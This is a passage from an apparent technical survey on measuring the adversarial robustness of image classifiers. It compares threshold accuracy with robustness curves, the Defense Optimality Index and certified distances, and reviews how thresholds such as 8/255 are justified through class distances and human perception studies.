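RobustBench also lists clean accuracy, so every entry gives two points on a model's robustness curve, one at zero and one at the fixed threshold. An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, about a point above the leader's, but its accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, 74 points below the leader's, so their curves must cross somewhere in between. The best ordinary classifiers have even higher clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ category have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.01 points below the best ordinary model.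 The mean loss is 7.59 points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Anyone who expects only tiny changes, or none, would rank the models very differently from the leaderboard.

### Estimating whole curves

Risse and colleagues admitted that curves for large networks took a lot of computation, because each curve requires finding the minimum distance for every test image. Scionis and colleagues addressed this problem in July 2026. They collected 30 robust models, labelled C1 to C20 for CIFAR-10 and I1 to I10 for ImageNet, and measured each on 1,000 images under L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

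The researchers started with seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Most could run again from five random starting points, and all could target, in turn, the nine wrong classes the model considered most likely. Each run could use up to 1,000 forward and backward passes in total, and they recorded the smallest distance it had found after every ten passes. Running everything on every new model would take too much computation, so they looked for a smaller set of runs that gives nearly the same curve.

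Their method builds the set in steps. At each step, it considers every way of giving one run more passes and calculates how much closer this would bring the resulting curves to those from all the attacks together, averaged over 17 of the models. It then picks the option with the largest gain per extra pass. If 100 passes for one attack would improve the match by 0.2 points and 500 passes for another would improve it by 0.5, the method picks the first, because it gains 0.002 points per pass rather than 0.001. The method saves the set at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can extend a short first test.

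The L∞ set with 12,000 passes uses 8,700 of them for repeated runs from random starting points. Trying different starting points seems to help more than searching longer, at least for these models.

On the 13 models not used to build the sets, the curves from 12,000 passes had an average match of 98.9% under L1 and 99.6% under L2 and L∞, where 100% means that the smaller set produced the same curve as the full collection of attacks. AutoAttack returns no distances, so for comparison the researchers ran it at ten thresholds per model and joined the results with straight lines. Their sets came at least as close as AutoAttack to the full collection's curve on all 13 models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. The sets did less well at the single thresholds of RobustBench, where AutoAttack kept a small advantage under L∞.

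### The area under the curve

To rank models without choosing a threshold, Scionis and colleagues use the area under the robustness curve. For a model f,

$$\mathrm{AUREC}(f) = \int_0^{T} A_f(t)\, dt ,$$

where A is again a fraction and T is a limit large enough for every model's curve to have reached zero. This area has a simple meaning. Each of the N samples adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to the sample's adversarial distance. The total area is therefore the mean adversarial distance:

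$$\mathrm{AUREC}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_f(x_i) .$$

For the ten samples in the earlier example, the worst-case distances add up to 17.4, so the area is 1.74.

The mean distance on its own is hard to read, since its scale depends on the norm and the images. The researchers divide it by the area for an imaginary best defence, which has, on every image, the largest distance that any model in the collection achieved. The result is the Defense Optimality Index:

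$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{AUREC}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\text{best}}} = \frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)} ,$$

where g runs over all the models. A model would reach 100% only if no other model had a larger distance on any image.

Suppose model A has distances of 1, 1 and 10 on three test images, and model B has distances of 2, 3 and 4. The imaginary best defence has the larger distance on each image, so its distances are 2, 3 and 10, a total of 15. The index is 12/15 = 80% for A and 9/15 = 60% for B. At a threshold of 1.5, however, B scores 100% and A only 33%.

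### How far the ranks move

To measure how unstable the usual rankings are, Scionis and colleagues first ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten thresholds per norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across these thresholds. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

Counting places can exaggerate how much the rankings change, because many of the models have similar accuracy. At the usual L2 threshold of 0.5, the eighth-place CIFAR-10 model has 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and the 13th-place model has 64.2%, a difference of 31 images out of 1,000. Near the ends of the range of thresholds, where most images pass or most fail, a few images can move a model several places.

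Some of the moves are far too large for this explanation. The table compares five CIFAR-10 models under L2, using the sets with 12,000 passes for both measures.

| Model | Norm used in training | Score at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | L2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | L∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
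| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 rises from 14th place to third. Its score at 0.5 is 8 points below C19's, but its mean distance is about 24% larger. C9 is more than 11 points behind C19 at 0.5, but the two have almost the same mean distance because C9's curve falls more slowly and crosses above C19's at a larger threshold. Neither C8 nor C19 was trained on the L2 norm, so there was no reason to expect their curves to have the same shape.

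Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the choice of threshold affects the ranking much less. No model's rank on the index is more than two places from its rank at 8/255. Most of these models were trained against L∞ changes, many of them with similar methods, and their curves mostly fall at similar rates. Three models at the bottom all score 0% at 8/255 but have index values of 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%.

### C4 and C6

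The exception at the top of the L∞ ranking involves C4 and C6, which were both trained against L∞ changes. Their scores match two entries on RobustBench, the source of the clean accuracies here.

| | C4 | C6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Threshold accuracy at 8/255 | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| Defense Optimality Index | 83.8% | 87.7% |

C4 leads by 3.5 points on ordinary images and by 1.2 points at 8/255. The second lead is only 12 of the 1,000 images, but RobustBench's own figures, 67.73% and 66.10%, differ by a similar amount. C6 leads by 3.9 points on the index.

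Both index values have the same denominator, so their ratio, 87.7/83.8 or about 1.05, is also the ratio of the mean distances. An attacker therefore needs a change about 5% larger on average to fool C6. These means count each image that a model gets wrong from the start as a distance of zero, and C6 has more such images. Among the images that each model classifies correctly, C6's mean distance is about 9% larger.

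C6 has the larger area, so its curve must be higher than C4's somewhere. C4 is ahead at zero and at 8/255, but its lead shrinks between the two, so C6 most likely overtakes it soon after 8/255. Scionis and colleagues report that only one pair of curves crossed beyond the usual L∞ threshold, those of the ImageNet models I1 and I3. From their figures, the curves of C4 and C6 must also cross, either at least once beyond 8/255 or, less plausibly, twice below it.

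Weak attacks probably don't explain the result. The set of attacks reached a match of 99.69% on C4 and 99.63% on C6, and the gap between the two index values is much larger than either shortfall from 100%. A new kind of attack could still find smaller distances for either C4 or C6.

C4 is the better choice against changes of at most 8/255, and it also makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images. C6 is better if larger changes are a real possibility and the extra robustness is worth losing 3.5 points of clean accuracy.

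### What the index leaves out

The index avoids choosing a threshold by giving equal weight to every size of change, but equal weighting is also a choice. In the example with three images, model A wins because of a single image with a distance of 10. If no attacker would ever make a change larger than 3, that image should count no more than one with a distance of 3. Capping the distances at 3 gives totals of 5 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. But the cap then has to be justified, just as the threshold did. Measured distances between classes confirm that very large changes can turn an image into one of another class, and robustness to such changes has no value.

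Failed attacks also distort a mean easily. One image with an infinite distance would make the index meaningless, and a search that returned a distance ten times too large would distort it less noticeably. At a fixed threshold, either error can change the count by at most one image.

Scionis and colleagues note that the index depends on which models are in the collection. Changing the collection affects the values more than the order. If a third model with distances of 0, 0 and 25 joined the example, the best possible total would rise from 15 to 30, and the values for A and B would fall from 80% and 60% to 40% and 30%. A would still lead B by the same ratio, because within one norm the index ranks models by their mean distance. Values from different collections are not comparable, so the researchers have published a fixed collection.

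All of their attacks use gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless may get a high index without being robust. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully. AutoAttack can expose some of them because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The researchers' collection could also include attacks of this kind, since the method needs only a distance for each sample.

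The index also leaves the choice of norm open. C6 is first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under L∞, but 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. MultiRobustBench, another public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, tests models against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. It ranks the models separately by average and worst-case performance. Its makers still had to choose the nine types and the maximum strength.

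### The case for one agreed threshold

A single threshold makes results from different years and laboratories comparable. The 98 models in the main RobustBench category were all tested with the same limit and the same standard attack, so one can tell that the best known score rose by about 30 points after 2018. If each paper had picked its own threshold, nobody could have ranked the models without retesting them all.

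Fixing the threshold in advance also prevents researchers from choosing it after seeing the results. Otherwise, where curves cross, the inventor of a new defence could report only the thresholds at which it outperforms others. Reporting the full curve prevents this too, but readers then have to decide which part matters, and the inventor can still draw their attention to the favourable part.

Testing at a single threshold also takes less computation, because an attack can stop at its first success instead of searching for the smallest change. The extra information in a curve is of little use to someone who already knows the largest change an attacker can make. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise practitioners to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their purpose, and for some purposes it matters at only one point.

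These arguments all favour agreeing on a threshold, but none shows that 8/255 is the right one. Agreement also gives researchers a reason to train for that limit and ignore anything beyond it. C1 comes from a paper on adversarial training against larger changes, and C18 is a more conventional adversarially trained network. At 8/255, C1 scores 51.2% and C18 scores 51.5%. On the index, C1 has 69.3% and C18 has 62.5%, so C1's mean distance is about 11% larger, a difference that a leaderboard at 8/255 doesn't measure.

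## Attempts to justify a threshold: class distances and human judgement

Rankings can change with the threshold, so the choice of threshold needs a reason. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual values, such as 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under L∞. One could justify a threshold as the largest change that people don't notice, the largest that doesn't alter the true class, or the largest that a real attacker can make.

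These standards can conflict on a single image. Raising every black pixel around a handwritten 3 to 0.2 turns the background visibly grey, but everyone still reads a 3. Someone who uploads the image as a file can easily make this change, but someone who writes the digit on a paper form can't.

### Half the distance between two classes

To find out how large a change must be to alter the true class, Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. They used 10,000 images from each of the collections below, excluding duplicates and corrupted images. The table gives the smallest distance in each collection, with half that distance in brackets.

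| Collection | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 (0.44) | 3.03 (1.52) | 19.2 (9.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 (0.18) | 2.00 (1.00) | 24.9 (12.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 (0.135) | 3.61 (1.81) | 130.8 (65.4) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 (0.035) | 0.90 (0.45) | 31.5 (15.7) |

Turning one of these MNIST digits into another almost always requires changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white, or the reverse, so even the closest pair is 0.88 apart in L∞ distance.

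Half the distance matters because an attacker can start from either image. Let x and x′ be two images with different labels at a distance D, and let m be their average, pixel by pixel. The image m is D/2 away from each of them. The classifier gives m only one answer, which must be wrong for x or for x′. At any threshold of D/2 or more, therefore, at least one of the two samples fails. (For L0, averaging would alter every pixel in which the images differ, but copying half of those pixels from x′ into x has the same effect.)

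Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved the converse. If samples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is right about every sample after any change smaller than r. It gives each input the class of the nearest sample. As with the prototypes of GLVQ, a change of size s can shift each distance by at most s, so for s < r

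$$\text{distance to own class} \;\le\; s \;<\; 2r - s \;\le\; \text{distance to any other class} .$$

The exact upper limit on thresholds that allow a perfect score is half the smallest distance between samples of different classes. Risse and colleagues put the start of the conflict between accuracy and robustness at the full distance, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. An attacker can turn one sample into another with a change of that size, but changes half as large can already move both samples to the same point, and a classifier cannot give that point both labels.

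The MNIST limits of 0.3 for L∞ and 1.5 for L2 are below the caps, though the L2 limit is only just below. Tramèr and Boneh's limits of 2 for L2 and 10 for L1 are above them. A limit above the cap rules out a perfect score on these images, but a classifier may have to fail on only one sample in 10,000 if only one pair is that close. For traffic signs, 8/255 (0.031) is just under the cap, while the MNIST limit of 0.3 would be more than eight times the cap.

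Adding images to a collection can lower its cap but never raise it. Yang and colleagues searched the full training sets and found smallest L∞ distances of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, which lowers the caps to about 0.37 and 0.106 (27/255). For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three of the 73,257 images. Two of the three were copies of one picture with different labels, which would have put the cap at zero.

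Such conflicts are more common in tabular data. Of the 13 datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five contained samples with nearly identical features but different labels. Separating the classes in these five required removing 3% to 32% of the samples.

A threshold below the cap ensures only that no two samples in the collection conflict. It may allow changes that alter the true class, because a collection contains very few of the possible images. For example, the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so it may lack a slightly odd 5 that lies close to a 3. Just below the cap, a classifier must keep the original label for an image that is almost halfway to another class, even if people can no longer tell what it shows.

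### Changes that people notice

A threshold for invisible changes has to come from tests on people. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw 50 images, ten photographs in five versions: the original and four adversarial examples, with L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before the test, the researchers showed them two altered images, one at 8/255 and one at 1/255, each with an unaltered image.

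People missed almost all the changes at 1/255, but spotted most at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Four fifths of the images were altered, and a person who always answered "altered" would have caught every one, but the misses at 1/255 show that people weren't doing this. Participants knew what to look for and saw the same bird several times, so someone who sees one image without a warning would probably notice less.

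Another test at the same limit gave a very different result. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process both images and text, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. They flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The two tests used different images, attacks and procedures, but a second experiment in the 2026 paper suggests that the attack alone can greatly affect how visible the changes are. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255. All the images were altered, but the participants were told that half were, and they picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. An L∞ limit caps how far each value can move, but how visible the change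 is also depends on the pattern it forms.

Some researchers therefore no longer call changes of 8/255 invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes them as small but "not strictly imperceptible", and uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to compare them with everyday image edits. The average LPIPS score was 0.067 for the attack, 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG, and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, also avoids the word "imperceptible", because an L∞ limit alone does not measure how much an image is distorted.

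Judgements of which changes are invisible can differ even within one application. For images of ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) judges changes of up to 8/255 invisible and changes of 16/255 or more noticeable. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical examples and chose the invisible level for each norm by majority vote: 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and 1 for L0.

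### Changes that alter what people see

A visible change may be acceptable if the picture still shows the same thing. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested this with 399 people, who chose the best of ten labels for each of 25 images. For each norm, one group saw original images, another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and a third saw images changed by a similar amount but meant to fool people as well.

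For L0, a researcher manually made the changes meant to fool people, using a photo editor. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm made both kinds of change by steering towards high or low structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Originals | Meant to fool only a network | Meant to fool people too |
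|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changes of the same size can therefore leave an image recognisable or make most people name something else. Images that look almost the same can also be far apart. Sharif and colleagues point to slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that differ from the originals by at least 15.8 in L2 and 0.87 in L∞.

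Most of these changes were much larger than the usual thresholds. The hand-made L0 changes altered about 35 pixels on average, compared with the MNIST limit of 12, and an L2 change of 6 is larger than the smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 classes. The L∞ change of 0.1, about 25/255, is three times the usual limit. But although this is below the cap of 0.106 from the CIFAR-10 training set, people gave the original label only 36% of the time.

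Later studies found that changes at the usual thresholds can alter an image's true class. In a 2019 experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, people saw a new digit in 21 of 100 MNIST images altered by 0.3 in L∞. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues raised the limit to 0.4 in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), and the same automatic method changed the digit in 37 of 100 images.

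One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. People saw a new digit in 26% of these images at a limit of 0.3 and in 88% at 0.4, counting an image only if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new digit.

The difference in contrast probably explains the jump. At a limit of 0.3, an old white stroke can fade to 0.7 and a new one can rise from black to 0.3, so the old stroke remains much brighter. At 0.4, the strokes can reach 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the digit much easier to redraw.

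A high score at 0.4 can therefore mean that a model is wrong by human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another.

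Undefended networks did better on such images. When people saw a new digit at 0.3, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with them 33% of the time and ABS agreed 14% of the time, while Binary ABS and an adversarially trained network never did. However, the undefended network in the 2019 experiment had never agreed with people on such images. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

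### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

RobustBench's limits were meant to be too small to change an image's true class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for CIFAR-10 using their own network, which leads the L∞ leaderboard with 73.71%. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, labelled the altered versions of these images. The three people then labelled the originals.

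People labelled the altered images correctly about 25% less often than the originals. The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class. In the rest, people could not clearly see any object.

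If people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers also extrapolated from their training runs to unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, and predicted that network accuracy would level off near 90%. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

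The three labellers were a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack. All the images came from an attack on one very robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. An attack on an ordinary network at the same threshold of 8/255 might therefore produce far fewer invalid images.

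Yang and colleagues concluded that nothing in the CIFAR-10 images prevents a classifier from being both accurate and robust at 8/255. This is compatible with the ceiling of about 90%, because their ideal classifier keeps the dataset's label for every change within the limit, including changes that make people see something else. If the 727 judgements are right, a network can score above about 93% at 8/255 only by keeping some labels that people would reject.

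### Why one number does not suit every image

Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that alters the true class of an image x as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : \text{people see a different class in } x+\delta \,\} .$$

This size varies from image to image. At a threshold above ε*(x), a classifier can count as robust on x only if its label stays the same when the true class changes. At a lower threshold, the score leaves out larger changes that don't affect the class. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple made a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch clearly recognisable, so no L2 threshold can include this noise and exclude the pineapple.

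Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each image, which would require either a reliable automatic method or a person to check every image. A better measure of distance could also help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

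### Changes within an attacker's reach

Some attackers don't need their changes to be small or hidden. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers trying to get spam or malicious programs past a filter. A malware author can't alter arbitrary bytes, because the program might stop working, but can add an unused section of any length. A spammer can add ordinary words to a message. Seven extra words were enough to get every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for another.

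The researchers therefore restricted the kind of change rather than its size. The attacker could only add content to a program, but could keep adding until more made no difference. The attack got 95.4% of malicious files past an ordinary network, but only 0.6% past a network with no negative weights, in which added content should never count as evidence that a file is harmless. The second network was less accurate on unaltered files, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%. Unlike an unlimited attack on images, this attack clearly separates the two models, because the attacker can't remove the malicious content.

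An attacker's access often sets no limit on changes to a photograph, since someone who uploads a file can set every pixel freely, which corresponds to an L∞ limit of 255/255. But people in Redgrave and Czajka's test noticed most changes at 4/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images no longer keep their class at 8/255. An attacker who has to get past a human moderator is limited by what the moderator notices, so the threshold again depends on tests with people.

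### Choosing the number by eye

Fleshman and colleagues also tested image classifiers, and for these they did limit the size of the change. Attacks on their networks often succeeded by changing an image until nobody could recognise it. To choose a limit, they looked at CIFAR-10 examples with L1 changes of between 10 and 1,000. An image of a truck altered by 10 was still clearly a truck, but at 400 the original object was no longer recognisable, and at 1,000 nothing was left of the image. They set the limit at 60, because they considered a change of that size visible but about the largest that still left the class recognisable. They counted any attack that needed a larger change as a failure.

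This method assumes that a few examples represent the whole collection and that the researchers' judgement matches everyone else's. The researchers also knew what each picture showed before the attack, which makes an altered object easier to recognise. Other attacks may spread the same total change differently. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L1 limit of 60 allows a change of about 5/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, or a complete change from black to white in 20 pixels. Scionis and colleagues use a limit of 12 for the same images.

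For CIFAR-10, a limit of 60 is just below the cap of 65.4 from Risse and colleagues' measurements. But Fleshman and colleagues applied the same limit to MNIST, where the closest digits of different classes are only 19.2 apart. An attacker could therefore replace some digits with real examples of another digit using about a third of the limit.

### Choosing the number by a target success rate

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, replaced human judgement with a calculation. They worked with tables of data, such as loan applications and payment records, for which nobody can judge by eye whether a change is small. Their reference model is an ordinary random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. They look for the L∞ threshold t at which an attack succeeds on 10% of the samples that the forest classifies correctly:

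$$1 - \frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = 0.1 ,$$

where A(t) is threshold accuracy and A(0) is clean accuracy. The search starts with a guess for t, uses an exact solver to find out which samples an attacker could change successfully within t, and adjusts the guess until the success rate is close to 10%. For forests of moderate size, the solver can settle each case with certainty, so a weak attack can't distort the threshold.

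Gerlach and colleagues chose a low target because detectors are likely to flag large changes. The method assumes that 10% is the right target and that the forest is a sensible reference. It doesn't test whether a change of size t is realistic or would alter the correct answer.

Setting the threshold from a target success rate also ties it to the reference model. In the earlier example with ten images, the classifier got nine right, and the smallest distance among these was 0.4, so a target of one success in nine gives a threshold of 0.4. A reference model with distances twice as large would give 0.8. Gerlach and colleagues show the effect of forest size for four datasets, and on three of them deeper trees led to smaller thresholds. The number of trees made little difference.

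They then used the thresholds to compare eight training methods, including new random forests with settings tuned for both accuracy and robustness. The success rates in the last column follow from the median accuracies they report.

| Dataset | Threshold | Success rate on the new forests |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 10% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 29% |
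| Adult (census records) | 0.0033 | 1% |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 87% |

The rate is close to the intended 10% on only two of the six datasets, although the reference models were also random forests. Chance also affects the thresholds. For the malware data, they averaged 0.007 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Within one study, the method gives every model the same threshold and usually avoids one so small or so large that all the scores look alike. But the reference forest's own score at that threshold means little, because the method chooses the threshold to make that score 90% of the forest's clean accuracy. A team that starts from a deeper forest may also get a smaller threshold and, as a result, rank the same defences differently.

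## Certified distances: a score that no attack can lower

An attack-based score is only an upper limit on the true score. A certificate limits the score from below. It is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a given sample. Let ℓ(x) be that size, or 0 if the classifier is already wrong about x. Certified threshold accuracy is the share of samples whose proven size is greater than the threshold:

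$$C_p(t) = \frac{100\%}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \ell_p(x_i) > t \,\right] .$$

A sample that passes with its lower bound also passes with its true distance. Together with the upper limit from attacks, this gives

$$\text{certified score} \;\le\; \text{true score} \;\le\; \text{attack-based score} .$$

A new attack can lower the attack-based score and a better proof can raise the certified score, but neither changes the other score. Some papers on certified defences plot the certified score over many thresholds. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) points out that such a plot gives the distribution of the lower bounds.

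With the inequality, we can also prove that one model is more robust than another, which we can't do with two attack-based scores. If model A's certified score is higher than model B's attack-based score, at the same threshold and on the same samples, then A is more robust there, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

### Five samples with two bounds each

Suppose a researcher has both bounds for five images under L2:

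| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven lower bound | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Smallest distance found by an attack | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

At t = 1.5, samples 4 and 5 pass with their lower bounds, so the certified score is 40%. Sample 3 also passes with its attack distance, which makes the attack-based score 60%. The true score is either 40% or 60%, depending on sample 3. Finding an adversarial example of size 1.4 for that image would show that the score is 40%, while proving that no adversarial example exists up to size 1.6 would show that it is 60%.

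The bounds for sample 4 are 0.7 apart, but both are above 1.5, so the sample counts toward both scores at this threshold. At t = 2, its bounds fall on either side of the threshold, and the certified score is 20% while the attack-based score is 40%. At t = 1, samples 2 and 3 are both undecided, and the scores are 40% and 80%. The median adversarial distance is between 0.9 and 1.9.

### A safe radius for prototype classifiers

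Proving a lower bound is hard for most neural networks but very easy for prototype classifiers. The 2019 study of these classifiers had linked their robustness to the hypothesis margin without proof. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved the link in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*.

Let a be the distance from an image x to w⁺, the closest prototype of the correct class, and let b be the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The classifier is right, so a < b. By the triangle inequality, a change of size s increases the first distance by at most s and reduces the second by at most s. The correct prototype therefore stays closer as long as a + s < b − s, which is the same as

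$$s < \frac{b-a}{2} .$$

Half the difference between the two distances is therefore a safe radius. The classifier has to compute a and b anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Randomized smoothing, a method for neural networks, takes 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 test image. GLVQ can certify all 10,000 in that time. A classifier could even check the margin of every input it receives and abstain when the margin is too small.

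The argument works in any norm, if the classifier measures distances in the same norm that limits the attacker. It also works for seminorms, which can assign a size of 0 to a nonzero change. GMLVQ uses a seminorm, so its certificate limits the size of a change after multiplication by its matrix Ω, not the change's L2 size. This is consistent with GMLVQ's low L2 score in the 2019 study.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the certificate with attacks, using projected gradient descent for L∞ and the Carlini and Wagner attack for L2. The table lists accuracies, converted from their error rates.

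| Classifier | Norm and threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, MNIST | L∞, 0.1 | 96.3% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| GLVQ, MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 96.3% | 79.4% | 83.6% |
| GLVQ, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.7% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| GLVQ, MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 95.8% | 34.4% | 67.6% |
| GTLVQ, MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 97.1% | 44.7% | 74.1% |
| GTLVQ, CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 51.0% |

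The L∞ rows come from versions of GLVQ that measure distance in L∞. On MNIST, the L∞ version has a certified score of 79.4% at a threshold of 0.3. The 2019 prototype models all used Euclidean distance or a variant of it, and none scored above 5% under attack at that threshold.

The two L∞ scores are never more than about 4 points apart, so the true scores are known to within about 4 points. The gap is about 30 points under L2 on MNIST, and the two scores alone don't show whether the certificate was too loose or the attack too weak.

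### Exact distances under L2

Voráček and Hein resolved this in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* by computing the exact distances. Under L2, the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface, so the formula for linear classifiers applies. If D is the distance between the two prototypes, the distance from the image to that surface is

$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D} = \frac{b-a}{2} \cdot \frac{a+b}{D} .$$

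The first factor on the right is the safe radius from the margin. The second is how many times larger the distance is than this radius. It is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 only if the image lies on the line segment between the prototypes.

In another two-pixel example, the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (1, 0.1). The image (0.3, 0) is almost on the line between them, and its margin and exact distance are both about 0.204. The image (0.3, 0.8) is well off the line, and its margin is 0.068 while its exact distance is 0.124. An MNIST image can differ from both prototypes in hundreds of pixels that don't help separate the two classes, so the ratio of exact distance to margin can be much larger.

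When each class has several prototypes, the attacker must bring the image closer to some wrong prototype than to every correct one. For each wrong prototype, the images that meet this condition form a region with flat sides. Finding the point in this region nearest the original image is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. The smallest of these distances over all wrong prototypes is the adversarial distance. Voráček and Hein also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, a constraint that the margin bound leaves out.

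Their own MNIST model has 400 prototypes per digit, so each image has 3,600 prototypes of the wrong digits, but quick lower bounds rule out nearly all of them. For 32.6% of the correctly classified images, the quick bound was exact. The others each required solving an average of 1.8 optimisation problems. Certification took about half a second per image.

For the 2020 GLVQ model, the exact score at 1.58 is 67.1%, so the attack overestimated it by half a percentage point and the certificate underestimated it by 33 points. For Voráček and Hein's model, the mean safe radius computed from the margin is 0.39, while the mean exact distance is 1.99.

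They trained that model to maximise the average of the quick lower bounds, with each bound capped at a fixed size R. Without the cap, training could make a few images extremely safe and leave many others fragile. The capped average is the area under the certified robustness curve up to R, so the training target summarises threshold accuracy. The next table compares the model at an L2 threshold of 1.58 with older classifiers and with five neural networks that other researchers designed or trained for certification.

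| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ, 2020 | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRob network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
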